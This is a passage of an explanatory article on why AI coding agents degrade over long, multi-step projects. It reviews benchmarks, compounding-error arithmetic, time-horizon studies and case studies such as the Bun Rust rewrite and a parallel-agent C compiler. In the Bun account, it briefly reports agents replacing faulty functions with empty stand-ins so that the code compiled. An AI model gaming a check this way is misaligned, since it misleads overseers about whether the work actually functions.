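Sharing half the tokens doesn't make an edit correct, so the researchers compared those 97 cases with the developers' patches in detail. In five, the agent had written exactly the developer's patch before losing it, and in 25 it had come close. All five exact patches passed the full tests when the researchers resubmitted them. Agents therefore provably lost a correct patch in about one in 180 of these failures, though they may also have lost correct patches that looked different from the developer's.

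Repeated edits that left no lasting change were more common in longer runs, perhaps because hard problems cause both the edits and the long runs. Overwriting a nearly correct patch was equally common in short and long runs (its correlation with run length was 0.001), so it is difficult to attribute to a growing context.

A harness could save each version that passes the tests and restore it if later edits make things worse. This would have preserved the five exact patches only if the agent's own tests, not just the benchmark's, had shown they were correct.

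### Security flaws after repeated improvement

Code can also lose protections that ordinary tests rarely cover. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure C and Java programs and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row. They found an average of 2.1 security flaws per program in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

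The number of flaws varied with the kind of improvement requested. Requests for new features led to 158 flaws, requests for speed or lower memory use to 124, vague requests to make the code better to 67, and requests for better security to 38. In one case, a vague request led the model to simplify a database function, which removed the safeguard against attackers entering database commands through a form.

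The abstract also reports 37.6% more critical flaws after five rounds, but the results don't show how the researchers calculated this figure. New features need new code, which can introduce flaws whoever writes it, and the experiment had no human programmers for comparison.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a larger follow-up, *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, which ran ten rounds of requests on 24 programs. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences ended with more flaws than they began with. The figures for three other models were 4.2% to 10.5%, but these counted only serious flaws, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's.

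Chen and colleagues also tested a gate that ran a security scanner after each round and rejected any change that introduced a new flaw. With the gate, the scanner found no sequence that had got worse, but a separate language model reviewing the code found new hidden weaknesses in 20.8% of sequences, compared with 12.5% without the gate. These figures correspond to about 20 and 12 sequences out of 96, so the increase could be due to chance, but the gate clearly didn't prevent such weaknesses. In one example, the coding model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that checked user input, which matched none of the scanner's rules. When Chen and colleagues identified the protective code in advance and rejected changes that removed it, the share of sequences with new hidden weaknesses fell to 2.1%.

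Repeated requests have worked better when each one named a specific fault. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) examined 5,968 sequences in which a model wrote configuration files for cloud servers and received error messages from a security checker. The share of checks that passed rose from 73% at the start to 83.4% after four repairs, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth.

Some repairs still undid earlier protections. In 13.8% of the sequences, at least one check that had passed later failed for some part of the configuration. In 3.3%, at least one check went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. Agyekum and Santos prefer the lower number, but it leaves out real losses, such as one of two storage areas losing its encryption. Steps that caused a regression changed 2.6 times as much code as other steps. Under the broader count, 36.6% of the failed checks later passed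 again.

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) likewise found that three rounds of security feedback repaired flaws without making the results less stable, and that most models gained a lot from the first round. In *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), further rounds helped most when the fault was in a single file and a test could clearly confirm the fix. When a repair affected several files, later rounds often dealt with its side effects.

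## Why agents do worse on their own earlier code

After an agent has worked on a project for many turns, its earlier work remains in both the transcript and the workspace. A new session clears only the transcript, so it should help a lot if agents get worse late in a project mainly because of the old conversation, but hardly at all if the main cause is the old code.

Suppose the user of the expense tracker opens a new session after turn 5 and asks for a second export button, for PDF files. The agent finds the existing export code and copies its structure, including the reference to a category field that no longer exists. Both buttons now fail with an error. Context drift can't be the cause, because the new session doesn't include the earlier conversation.

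### The same request from two starting points

*EvoCode-Bench* compares how well agents do when building on their own earlier code and on a correct version of the same project. Thirteen agents attempted its 26 tasks, which have 5 to 15 rounds each and 227 in total. Each round brings a new instruction, which may add a feature, correct earlier behaviour or overturn a basic assumption. In one 15-round task, the agent builds a command-line tool for processing data. Round 5 changes how the tool computes checksums, which are short codes for detecting altered files, and round 10 changes how it records them. After every round, hidden tests check the new requirements and all earlier ones still in force.

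Each agent gets two scores. For the persistent score, it keeps the same files and the same session throughout, and the run ends at the first round whose tests fail. The agent makes four attempts at each task, and a round counts if any attempt passes it. An attempt can pass round 6 only if it has passed rounds 1 to 5, so the score for a task comes to

(rounds passed by the longest-lasting attempt) / (rounds in the task)

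which is then averaged over the tasks. For the clean-start score, the harness first applies a correct reference solution for all the earlier rounds, and the agent makes one attempt at the next. That score is the share of the 227 rounds it passes.

| Agent | Clean-start score | Persistent score | Tasks finished in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 42.3% |
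| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 13.7 | 11.5% |

For 12 of the 13 agents, the clean-start score was 22 to 40 points higher. The later instructions don't seem to be much harder in themselves, since the clean-start pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. Over the same rounds, the persistent pass rate fell from 26.9% to 15.8%. Agents also became less consistent. In round 1, all four attempts passed in 67% of the cases where at least one did, and by round 5 this had fallen to 20%.

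### How much of the gap comes from the stopping rule

A large gap between clean-start and persistent scores could appear even if agents' own code didn't make later rounds harder, so these results don't prove that it does. Suppose a task has ten rounds, and an agent always fails the third but can always do the other nine, regardless of the code it starts from. Its clean-start score is 90%, but its persistent score is 20% because every run ends in round 3.

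The stopping rule also affects a more direct comparison, in which agents could pass from a clean start 57% of the rounds they failed in persistent runs. The count of failed rounds evidently includes rounds that came after a run had already ended. It contains 886 failures at round 1 and 2,931 at round 7, although far fewer runs got that far, and a separate analysis of token use found only 54 runs that failed while working on round 6. Agents never attempted most of the rounds counted as failures, so the 57% is close to the ordinary clean-start pass rate and is weak evidence about inherited damage.

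Among the remaining runs, the chance of passing the next round didn't fall overall. The average pass rates imply that when at least one attempt passed round 1, at least one also passed round 2 in 78% of cases. For the next three rounds, the figures were 74%, 85% and 93%. This doesn't show that inherited code is harmless, because the remaining runs are mostly from stronger agents on easier tasks. The drop in consistency is also partly a result of the test's design, since all four attempts can pass round 5 only if none failed earlier.

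*EvoCode-Bench* is a good measure of how long an agent can go before something stops working, which is what a user cares about, but a poor measure of why it stops working. It also carries over the session together with the files, so its results don't separate the effect of the old conversation from the effect of the old code.

### When only the files carry over

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own files from the previous checkpoint, but none of the earlier conversation. Each checkpoint runs in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and only the project folder carries over. Context can still build up while the agent works on one checkpoint, but the transcript cannot drift from one checkpoint to the next.

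The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose its own design and then build on it. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. The second checkpoint adds two more languages, the third adds searches based on code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote the rules for Python directly into its search function has to rework that code at the second checkpoint.

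None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests for the newest specification at 28.1% of checkpoints, but in nearly half of those cases it failed some test from an earlier checkpoint. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the newest models in the experiment, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

Later checkpoints may simply be harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't rule this out, because they didn't run those checkpoints from a correct version of the program. They were mainly interested in code quality, which they measured separately from whether the code worked.

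### Erosion and verbosity

Their first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions which are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches. Each function f gets a "mass":

mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines in f)

erosion = (total mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

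Take an invented program with a main function of complexity 9 and 25 lines, and two helper functions of complexity 3 and 16 lines each. The masses are 9 × 5 = 45 for the main function and 3 × 4 = 12 for each helper. No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. A new feature then needs four more branches. The agent can put them in either of two places:

| Where the new branches go | Resulting functions | Erosion |
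|---|---|---|
| Inside the main function | Main function grows to complexity 13 and 36 lines, mass 78 | 78 / (78 + 12 + 12) = 0.76 |
| In a new function | New function has complexity 5 and 16 lines, mass 20 | 0 |

Both versions could pass the same tests. The example shows what the measure detects, though the jump from 0 to 0.76 is extreme because the program is tiny and one function crossed the threshold.

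The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity rose in 75.5%. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code. In one problem, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function initially used a standard Python tool to read the user's options. By the end, the agent had replaced that tool with a hand-written loop that handled seven options one after another, each with the same pair of branches, and it never moved the repeated code into a separate function.

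### Comparison with projects written by people

Programs written by people also become more tangled as they grow. To see how agents compare, Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
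| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in averages is large and hardly depends on how popular the human projects are. Only 18 of the 473 human projects are more verbose than the average agent program.

The difference in speed is harder to interpret. Each step for the agents is a whole new specification, while each step for the human projects is a sampled commit, which can be a small change to a big program. An agent's program also starts out short, so one checkpoint can change most of it. The human sample includes only projects that people still maintain, which probably excludes many of the messiest.

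A high verbosity score isn't always a fault. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, is one of the few human projects that score above the agents' average, and it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Better prompts, same decline

Agents may write tangled code because their prompts don't tell them not to. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives to their plain prompt. One listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, deep nesting and needless checks. The other told the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then tidy it up.

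| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Habits to avoid | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |

Both prompts made the code much cleaner from the first checkpoint on, but it still got worse at each later checkpoint, at about the same rate as without the prompts. Only GPT-5.4, when given the list of habits to avoid, ended with slightly better code than it started with. The prompts also raised the average cost by 12.1%, and the cleaner programs mostly passed fewer checkpoints.

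A likely reason agents do worse on their own earlier code is that each checkpoint rewards the quickest way to fit a new feature into existing code, which is usually to add another branch to a function that already does the job. The instructions can't have faded over a long conversation, because the agent received them again at every checkpoint.

### Does tangled code make the next task harder?

The figures from Orlanski and colleagues give only weak support to the idea of "technical debt", that a quick solution today makes later work more expensive. A program's erosion had almost no correlation (−0.018) with the share of tests that passed at the next checkpoint. Higher erosion was associated with higher cost at the next checkpoint (0.167), but the number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 for passing tests and 0.502 for cost. Changing the threshold for counting a function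 as complicated made little difference.

If tangled code isn't the cause, some other property of an agent's earlier code may be. In two experiments from 2026, agents did the same task starting from human-written code and from agent-written code, but the results differed on how the agent-written code affected their work.

### The case for earlier failures

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark built from the histories of 50 Python projects. It has 100 sequences of three tasks, and each task is based on a real change. The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the project as the developers' patches left it and once from the project with the agent's own earlier changes. The instructions, model and hidden tests are the same in both runs, and every task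 begins in a new session, so only the files differ.

The comparison covers 1,996 pairs of runs from five coding systems, each used with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For every combination of system and model, the agents solved fewer new tasks when they started from their own code, by 5.6 percentage points on average. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. On the first task, where both runs in a pair start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs can't explain the gap.

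The researchers then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's own version of the project already failed any tests from earlier tasks:

| Agent's own version at the start | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
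| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The disadvantage appears only in the middle row. When the agent's earlier work passed its tests, the agent did about as well building on it as on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues also removed 28 pairs in which the agent had already solved the next task by accident or the check for this couldn't run, which left a difference of 2.7 points in favour of the agent's code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). They conclude that the disadvantage comes from failures that agents leave behind, and that agent code which passes its tests is no harder to build on than the developers' code.

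Part of the 14-point gap comes from the scoring. If a project already fails an old test, the agent can get full marks only by fixing a fault it hasn't been told about and can't see, because the tests are hidden. Scoring only the new task is fairer, and the loss was still 7.6 points. Some of the old tests also require the exact names the developers used, which an agent could not have guessed. When Pan and colleagues counted only the cases where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, the loss on the new task was 4.4 points.

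Many of the "failures left behind" probably came from unfinished work rather than from breaking features that had once worked. On average, agents solved only 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks started from a project in which the first was still unsolved. In 28% of all cases with earlier failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

An agent can repeat an old mistake by reusing its own code, as happened in python_unidiff, a project that reads patches. Claude Code, running the DeepSeek model, had to add a way to read a patch from a piece of text. The developers had wrapped the text so that the program could read it like an open file. The agent split it into lines instead, which lost the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text. The agent passed when it started from the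 developers' code and wrapped the text as they had, but failed when it started from its own code and reused its faulty method. This resembles the self-conditioning described earlier, in which a model's past errors make new ones more likely, but here the error reached the model through a source file in a new session.

### A change that passed its tests and still caused trouble

Another of their cases fits the conclusion less well. In parse_crontab, a project that reads schedules for recurring jobs, Claude Code with the same model had to make the program work under Python 3, which had dropped some names from Python 2. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, so any code in it could keep using them. The agent replaced the old names only inside the one function that the task's tests ran. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next.

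The third task was to make the program accept Sunday as the end of a weekday range. By then, the file contained newer code that used the old names. The developers' version defined those names, and the agent solved the task. In the version with the agent's earlier change, the names were undefined, and 8 of the 10 tests failed in code unrelated to weekdays.

This is ordinary technical debt, because the agent's earlier change passed every test and still made later work fail. It is a slightly odd example for a study of agents building on their own work, though, because the newer code came from later commits by the project's developers, who could rely on their own definitions. The same thing could easily happen in a project where people and agents both write code, which Pan and colleagues say they didn't study.

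Few tasks seem to fail only when the agent starts from its own earlier code. Among the 619 pairs left after the exclusions, 36 tasks succeeded only when the agent started from the developers' code, and 53 only when it started from its own. None of the tested features of the agent's earlier change explained the 36 cases, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it, but 36 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Tasks were more likely to succeed only from the agent's code when its earlier change had edited functions that the new task also needed.

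The benchmark has other limits. No run was repeated, the sequences are short, and the projects are small, with a median of 1,744 lines. The developers' own patches changed a median of 17 lines, so agents had little room to build up a bad design. Passing the tests shows only that the tested behaviour was right.

### The case against agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method named CodeThread. They took issues from four benchmarks and turned each into two steps. First, they deleted the contents of the functions the issue concerned, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent write them again. Then an agent had to resolve the original issue, starting from either this rewritten code or the human original.

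The rewritten code counted only if it passed all the tests that the human version passed. Every comparison therefore corresponds to the last row of the SWE-Maintain results, where the agent's earlier code passes its tests and the disadvantage disappears. Here it didn't disappear:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
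| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The figures show the change in success rate, in percentage points, when an agent built on agent code instead of human code. The rate was lower with agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the average loss over all the tasks was about 5.5 points. The FeatBench figures mean little, since a single task there changes the rate by more than six points. In 64.3% of the 454 cases where only one version led to success, that version was the human one, which is too large an imbalance to be chance. The loss was largest for refactoring, at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at 4.1.

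Patel and colleagues then tried to predict which version would lead to success. It helped to know whether the agent's rewrite had changed how the program checks its input or handles errors, but standard measures of the first step's complexity and length did not help. For example, the human version might stop with an error where the agent's version silently used an empty value. When the rewrite had changed either of these behaviors, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. Some of these changes are the same extra checks that caused over-guarding in the eight-request experiment, but here no existing test caught them.

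These differences explain only a small part of the loss. The full statistical model, which also included task difficulty and the size of the second change, predicted the winner only modestly better than chance. When another language model examined the failures one by one, it traced 20.6% to a changed input check or error response. Most of the rest remain unexplained.

### Why the two experiments disagree

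One possible reason is the location of the agent's code. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites the functions that the next issue is about, so it has to deal with any oddities in them. In SWE-Maintain, by contrast, 55 of the 200 later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones. But Pan and colleagues found that overlap with the next task was associated with more success, which counts against this explanation.

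The selection of cases may matter more. Patel and colleagues discarded every rewrite that already resolved the later issue, because the second step would have been pointless. This also removed the cases where the agent's code was better than the original. They acknowledge the filter could bias the sample. Pan and colleagues removed such cases too, but found only ten, and their result hardly changed.

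Models may also do better on the human code because they have seen it before. The benchmarks use public projects, so a model may have encountered the original functions and even the correct fixes during training. A partly remembered fix will fit the original function better than a rewritten version of that function. Pan and colleagues raise this concern about their own experiment, but argue that such an advantage should have appeared in all their comparisons, including those where they found no gap. Patel and colleagues have no comparable check.

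The two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the usual measures of messy code failed to predict which tasks would go wrong, just as erosion failed to in *SlopCodeBench*, and the clearest causes of failure were differences in what the program does. Pan and colleagues emphasise differences that the tests for earlier tasks reveal, while Patel and colleagues emphasise differences that no test revealed at the time. The parse_crontab failure is of the second kind. Neither experiment shows that messiness is harmless in the long run, since SWE-Maintain stops after three tasks and CodeThread after two.

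Messy code might still slow agents down without making them fail. In *SlopCodeBench*, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, though the programs were also growing. In SWE-Maintain, agents that succeeded from both starting points used about 3% more tokens on their own code, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Longer project histories

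Two other benchmarks follow projects for longer, though they don't separate the causes as clearly. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of real project history, averaging 233 days and 71 commits. One agent compares the project with its future version, using the tests that still fail, and writes a short list of requirements. Another agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

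Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Even infrequent mistakes can produce such rates. If each round had a 7% chance of causing a regression, only about 23% of 20-round tasks would be free of them. On the problems that models solved, all 20 models' code tended to score below the human version on a standard maintainability index, although 15 of them tended to do better on surface matters such as naming and line length.

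*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, groups the commits of seven projects into 98 larger goals, many of which depend on earlier ones. Leading models that score above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38.03% when they had to reach these goals one after another in the same project. This latter score combines how much of the new behaviour works with how well the agent preserves the old behaviour. As the work went on, agents added new features steadily but didn't get better at protecting the old ones. Unrepaired faults spread to later goals that depended on the faulty code and eventually stopped progress. The agents that kept going longest explored the code before changing it and tested their work regularly.

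## What this means for long unattended coding work

A coding agent that works alone for a day may make thousands of edits and tool calls. If one breaks an export button, later work may build on the mistake before anybody notices. Some people therefore argue, using a short calculation, that long runs must fail.

### The compounding-error argument

The calculation has three premises:

1. Every step has the same chance e of introducing an error.
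2. Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the risk at any other.
3. Errors persist. No later step removes one, and a single error spoils the result.

A run of n steps then succeeds only if every step is right, which has probability

(1 − e)^n

If each step independently has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the run, a 100-step run has about a 37% chance of success. A 1,000-step run has about a 0.004% chance, or one in 23,000. Halving the error rate only about doubles the number of steps an agent can take with the same chance of success.

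The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a check follows every step and catches a share c of the errors, and the harness undoes each faulty step and tries again. If the check never rejects correct work, the chance that an accepted step contains an error is

e′ = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

The top of the fraction is the chance that an error slips through, and the bottom is the chance that the check accepts the step. With e = 1%, the results are:

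| Share of errors the check catches | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

With a check that catches nine errors in ten, a run can be about ten times as long. The check adds little work because the harness repeats fewer than one step in a hundred.

Real checks are less even than this. A test suite catches nearly all errors of some kinds and none of others, however often it runs. More test runs would not have revealed the broken export button in the expense tracker, because no test covered it. A retry can also repeat the original mistake.

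The second premise fails too, because errors can cluster when a model relies on its own earlier output. Clustering alone would make perfect runs more common. Suppose 100-step runs contain one error on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs have none. If they always come in groups of five, about 82% of runs have none, but the rest have at least five. Self-conditioning is worse because it adds errors instead of regrouping them. It begins only after the first mistake, so it doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, but it makes a flawed run harder to correct.

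As for the first premise, some steps are much harder than others, and the error rate can rise during a run. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy fell as the conversation grew, even when the history contained no errors. The formula can therefore be too optimistic for an agent with no checks.

### How long a task agents can finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, which may be very different from the time the agent takes.

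Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If agents could not recover from errors, their error rates would have to halve every few months to sustain this pace.

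A 50% success rate is low for unsupervised work. If success fell with task length as the compounding argument assumes, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about nine hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. METR didn't measure the 80% and 99% figures, but they illustrate how much the horizon depends on the required reliability.

The exact number of hours is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

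Agents do worse when no automatic check exists. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Choosing a design that will still suit a program after 50 more requests is probably more like that task than like fixing a failing test.

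Time horizons may also overstate what agents can do in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's figures for its internal AI use, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which used a general index of model ability, and from differences in how each company defines a task. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Those tasks weren't limited to programming.

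### Long projects that succeeded

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of model use. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.)

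The agents had an unusually good way to check their work. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a different language from the old and new programs, so the agents could run the same tests on both. On Linux, the suite makes about 1.39 million comparisons. The whole suite passed on every platform before the merge, and nobody skipped or deleted a test.

Sumner supervised the work closely. He spent about three hours agreeing on translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that, he watched the output for most of the 11 days and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents that had to make the code compile replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

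The compounding argument partly holds for Bun. The project took 6,778 commits, and 19 known regressions got past the tests, or about one for every 357 commits. At that rate, a run of this length had practically no chance of being error-free. The project still succeeded because the team could find and fix the regressions one at a time.

A huge test suite missed one of those regressions. Code that tracks files for automatic reloading was inside a debugging check. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version and failed for some users.

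GitHub took a more gradual approach when it rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the result at 800,000 lines of Rust and thinks a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are added to a project. The old and new code worked together during the move, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions.

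Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, but that engineer had a team for support. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is a lot to review closely.

The developer Danjou used much smaller pieces when moving a command-line tool from Python to Rust, a language he can't write. Each pull request was a few hundred lines long, so a person could review it in one sitting. The agents could have generated all the code in a few days, but the migration took about a month. Danjou didn't let the model decide what counted as correct. The old tool stayed in use, and the team ran both versions side by side to compare them.

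In each of these projects, something outside the agents' control defined the correct result before they started. The user of the expense tracker had no such fixed definition, because each request changed what counted as correct.

### Long projects that got into trouble

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project with much less human involvement. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini wrote the tests and the harness but let the agents choose their own tasks.

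The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build Linux, one of the largest C programs. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, compared it to "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by the software developer Willison.

But near the end, the agents frequently broke old features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with a stricter gate that ran the tests on each new commit. This didn't fully solve the problem, and new features and fixes still broke existing behaviour when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. One limitation was the lack of a working component needed to start Linux on some processors. The agents never got this component working and used GCC, an existing compiler, for that step instead.

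The earlier model of fixing and breaking predicts this kind of stall as a program gains features. Carlini attributed the limit to the language model's ability, and later models may well get further before reaching it.

HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for supervising coding agents, had a worse result. According to *Dex Horthy*, the Agentic AI Foundation's 2026 interview with the company's founder, HumanLayer's agents worked with light supervision for three or four months. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover from it. They ended up with 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, including four processes that communicated in several different ways, and the company abandoned the whole codebase.

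One company's account, told by a founder who sells a remedy, is weak evidence of how often this happens. The experiment also left bad code in place, which made failure more likely than in an ordinary project. But it ran far longer than the experiments that found little harm from messy code, since those stopped after two or three tasks.

Horthy also ran newer models on six problems from *SlopCodeBench*. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed ten of the 30 checkpoints. That rate is higher than GPT-5.5's on the full benchmark, but the sets of problems differ and the sample is small. All the models still accumulated defects as the problems went on.

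Length alone doesn't explain why HumanLayer's code collapsed. OpenAI built a product of about a million lines in five months without any handwritten code, according to *Harness Engineering* (ericfode, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's own account. The difference is that three to seven engineers worked on it throughout, designing the environment, specifying what they wanted and building ways for the agents to get feedback. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, so people were directing the work in fairly small steps.

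### Working methods for long runs

The compiler and Bun projects used similar methods. One cycle of a long run that combined them would go like this:

1. The harness starts a new session with an empty transcript. The agent reads notes about finished work, remaining tasks and approaches that have failed.
2. The agent picks one small task and writes a file that reserves it, so that no other agent starts the same one.
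3. The agent makes the change and runs the most relevant tests.
4. Two other agents receive only the patch and look for reasons why it is wrong. Another agent then makes any corrections.
5. The harness runs the wider test suite. If a test that used to pass now fails, it restores the last good commit.
6. If the tests pass, the agent commits the change, updates the notes and releases the task.

The evidence for small tasks is fairly good. Feng and colleagues found that agents did better when they received requirements in stages rather than all at once. Small tasks also let agents work in parallel. When Carlini's 16 agents first tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. He then had GCC compile most of the files and gave each agent's compiler a different random part of the rest. This narrowed each failure to a small group of files, so the agents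 could fix different bugs at the same time.

The evidence for starting fresh sessions is more mixed. A long history of finished tasks hurt in *No Reset*, but a long history of the current task helped in *EdgeBench*. These results suggest starting a new session between tasks rather than in the middle of one. However, a new session doesn't repair the files, and the programs in *SlopCodeBench* got worse even with a new session at every checkpoint.

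Support for progress notes comes mostly from practice. Carlini told the agents to update their notes often because each new session began with no memory of the project. OpenAI describes a similar demonstration, in which Codex kept a written plan while rewriting a tool, and a "watchdog" agent compared the work with the requirements. Neither account includes a comparison without the notes. Outdated notes can do harm, since agents usually follow an old rules file even when all the code contradicts it. The most useful entries are probably the user's limits on what to change, because an agent can't learn those from the code.

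The calculation above implies that the harness needs commits as restore points, because a check can remove an error only if there is an earlier version to restore. The closest experimental evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose agents solved more issues when a restarted run could reuse or discard the old edits. Restore points are risky when several agents share the same files. Soon after the Bun translation began, one agent set aside all uncommitted changes, another brought them back, and then a full reset erased some of the work. Sumner banned every version-control command except those that commit a specific file.

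Using tests as gates has the strongest support. In the eight-request experiment, a gate prevented most of DeepSeek-V3's loss of old behaviour. Running every test after every change can be too slow in a large project, so each compiler agent could run a fixed random sample of 1% or 10% instead. Because an agent's sample never changed, a new failure in it was a real regression. The samples differed between agents, and 16 independent samples of 10% would together cover about 81% of the tests. The full suite still has to run at some point to catch regressions that the samples miss.

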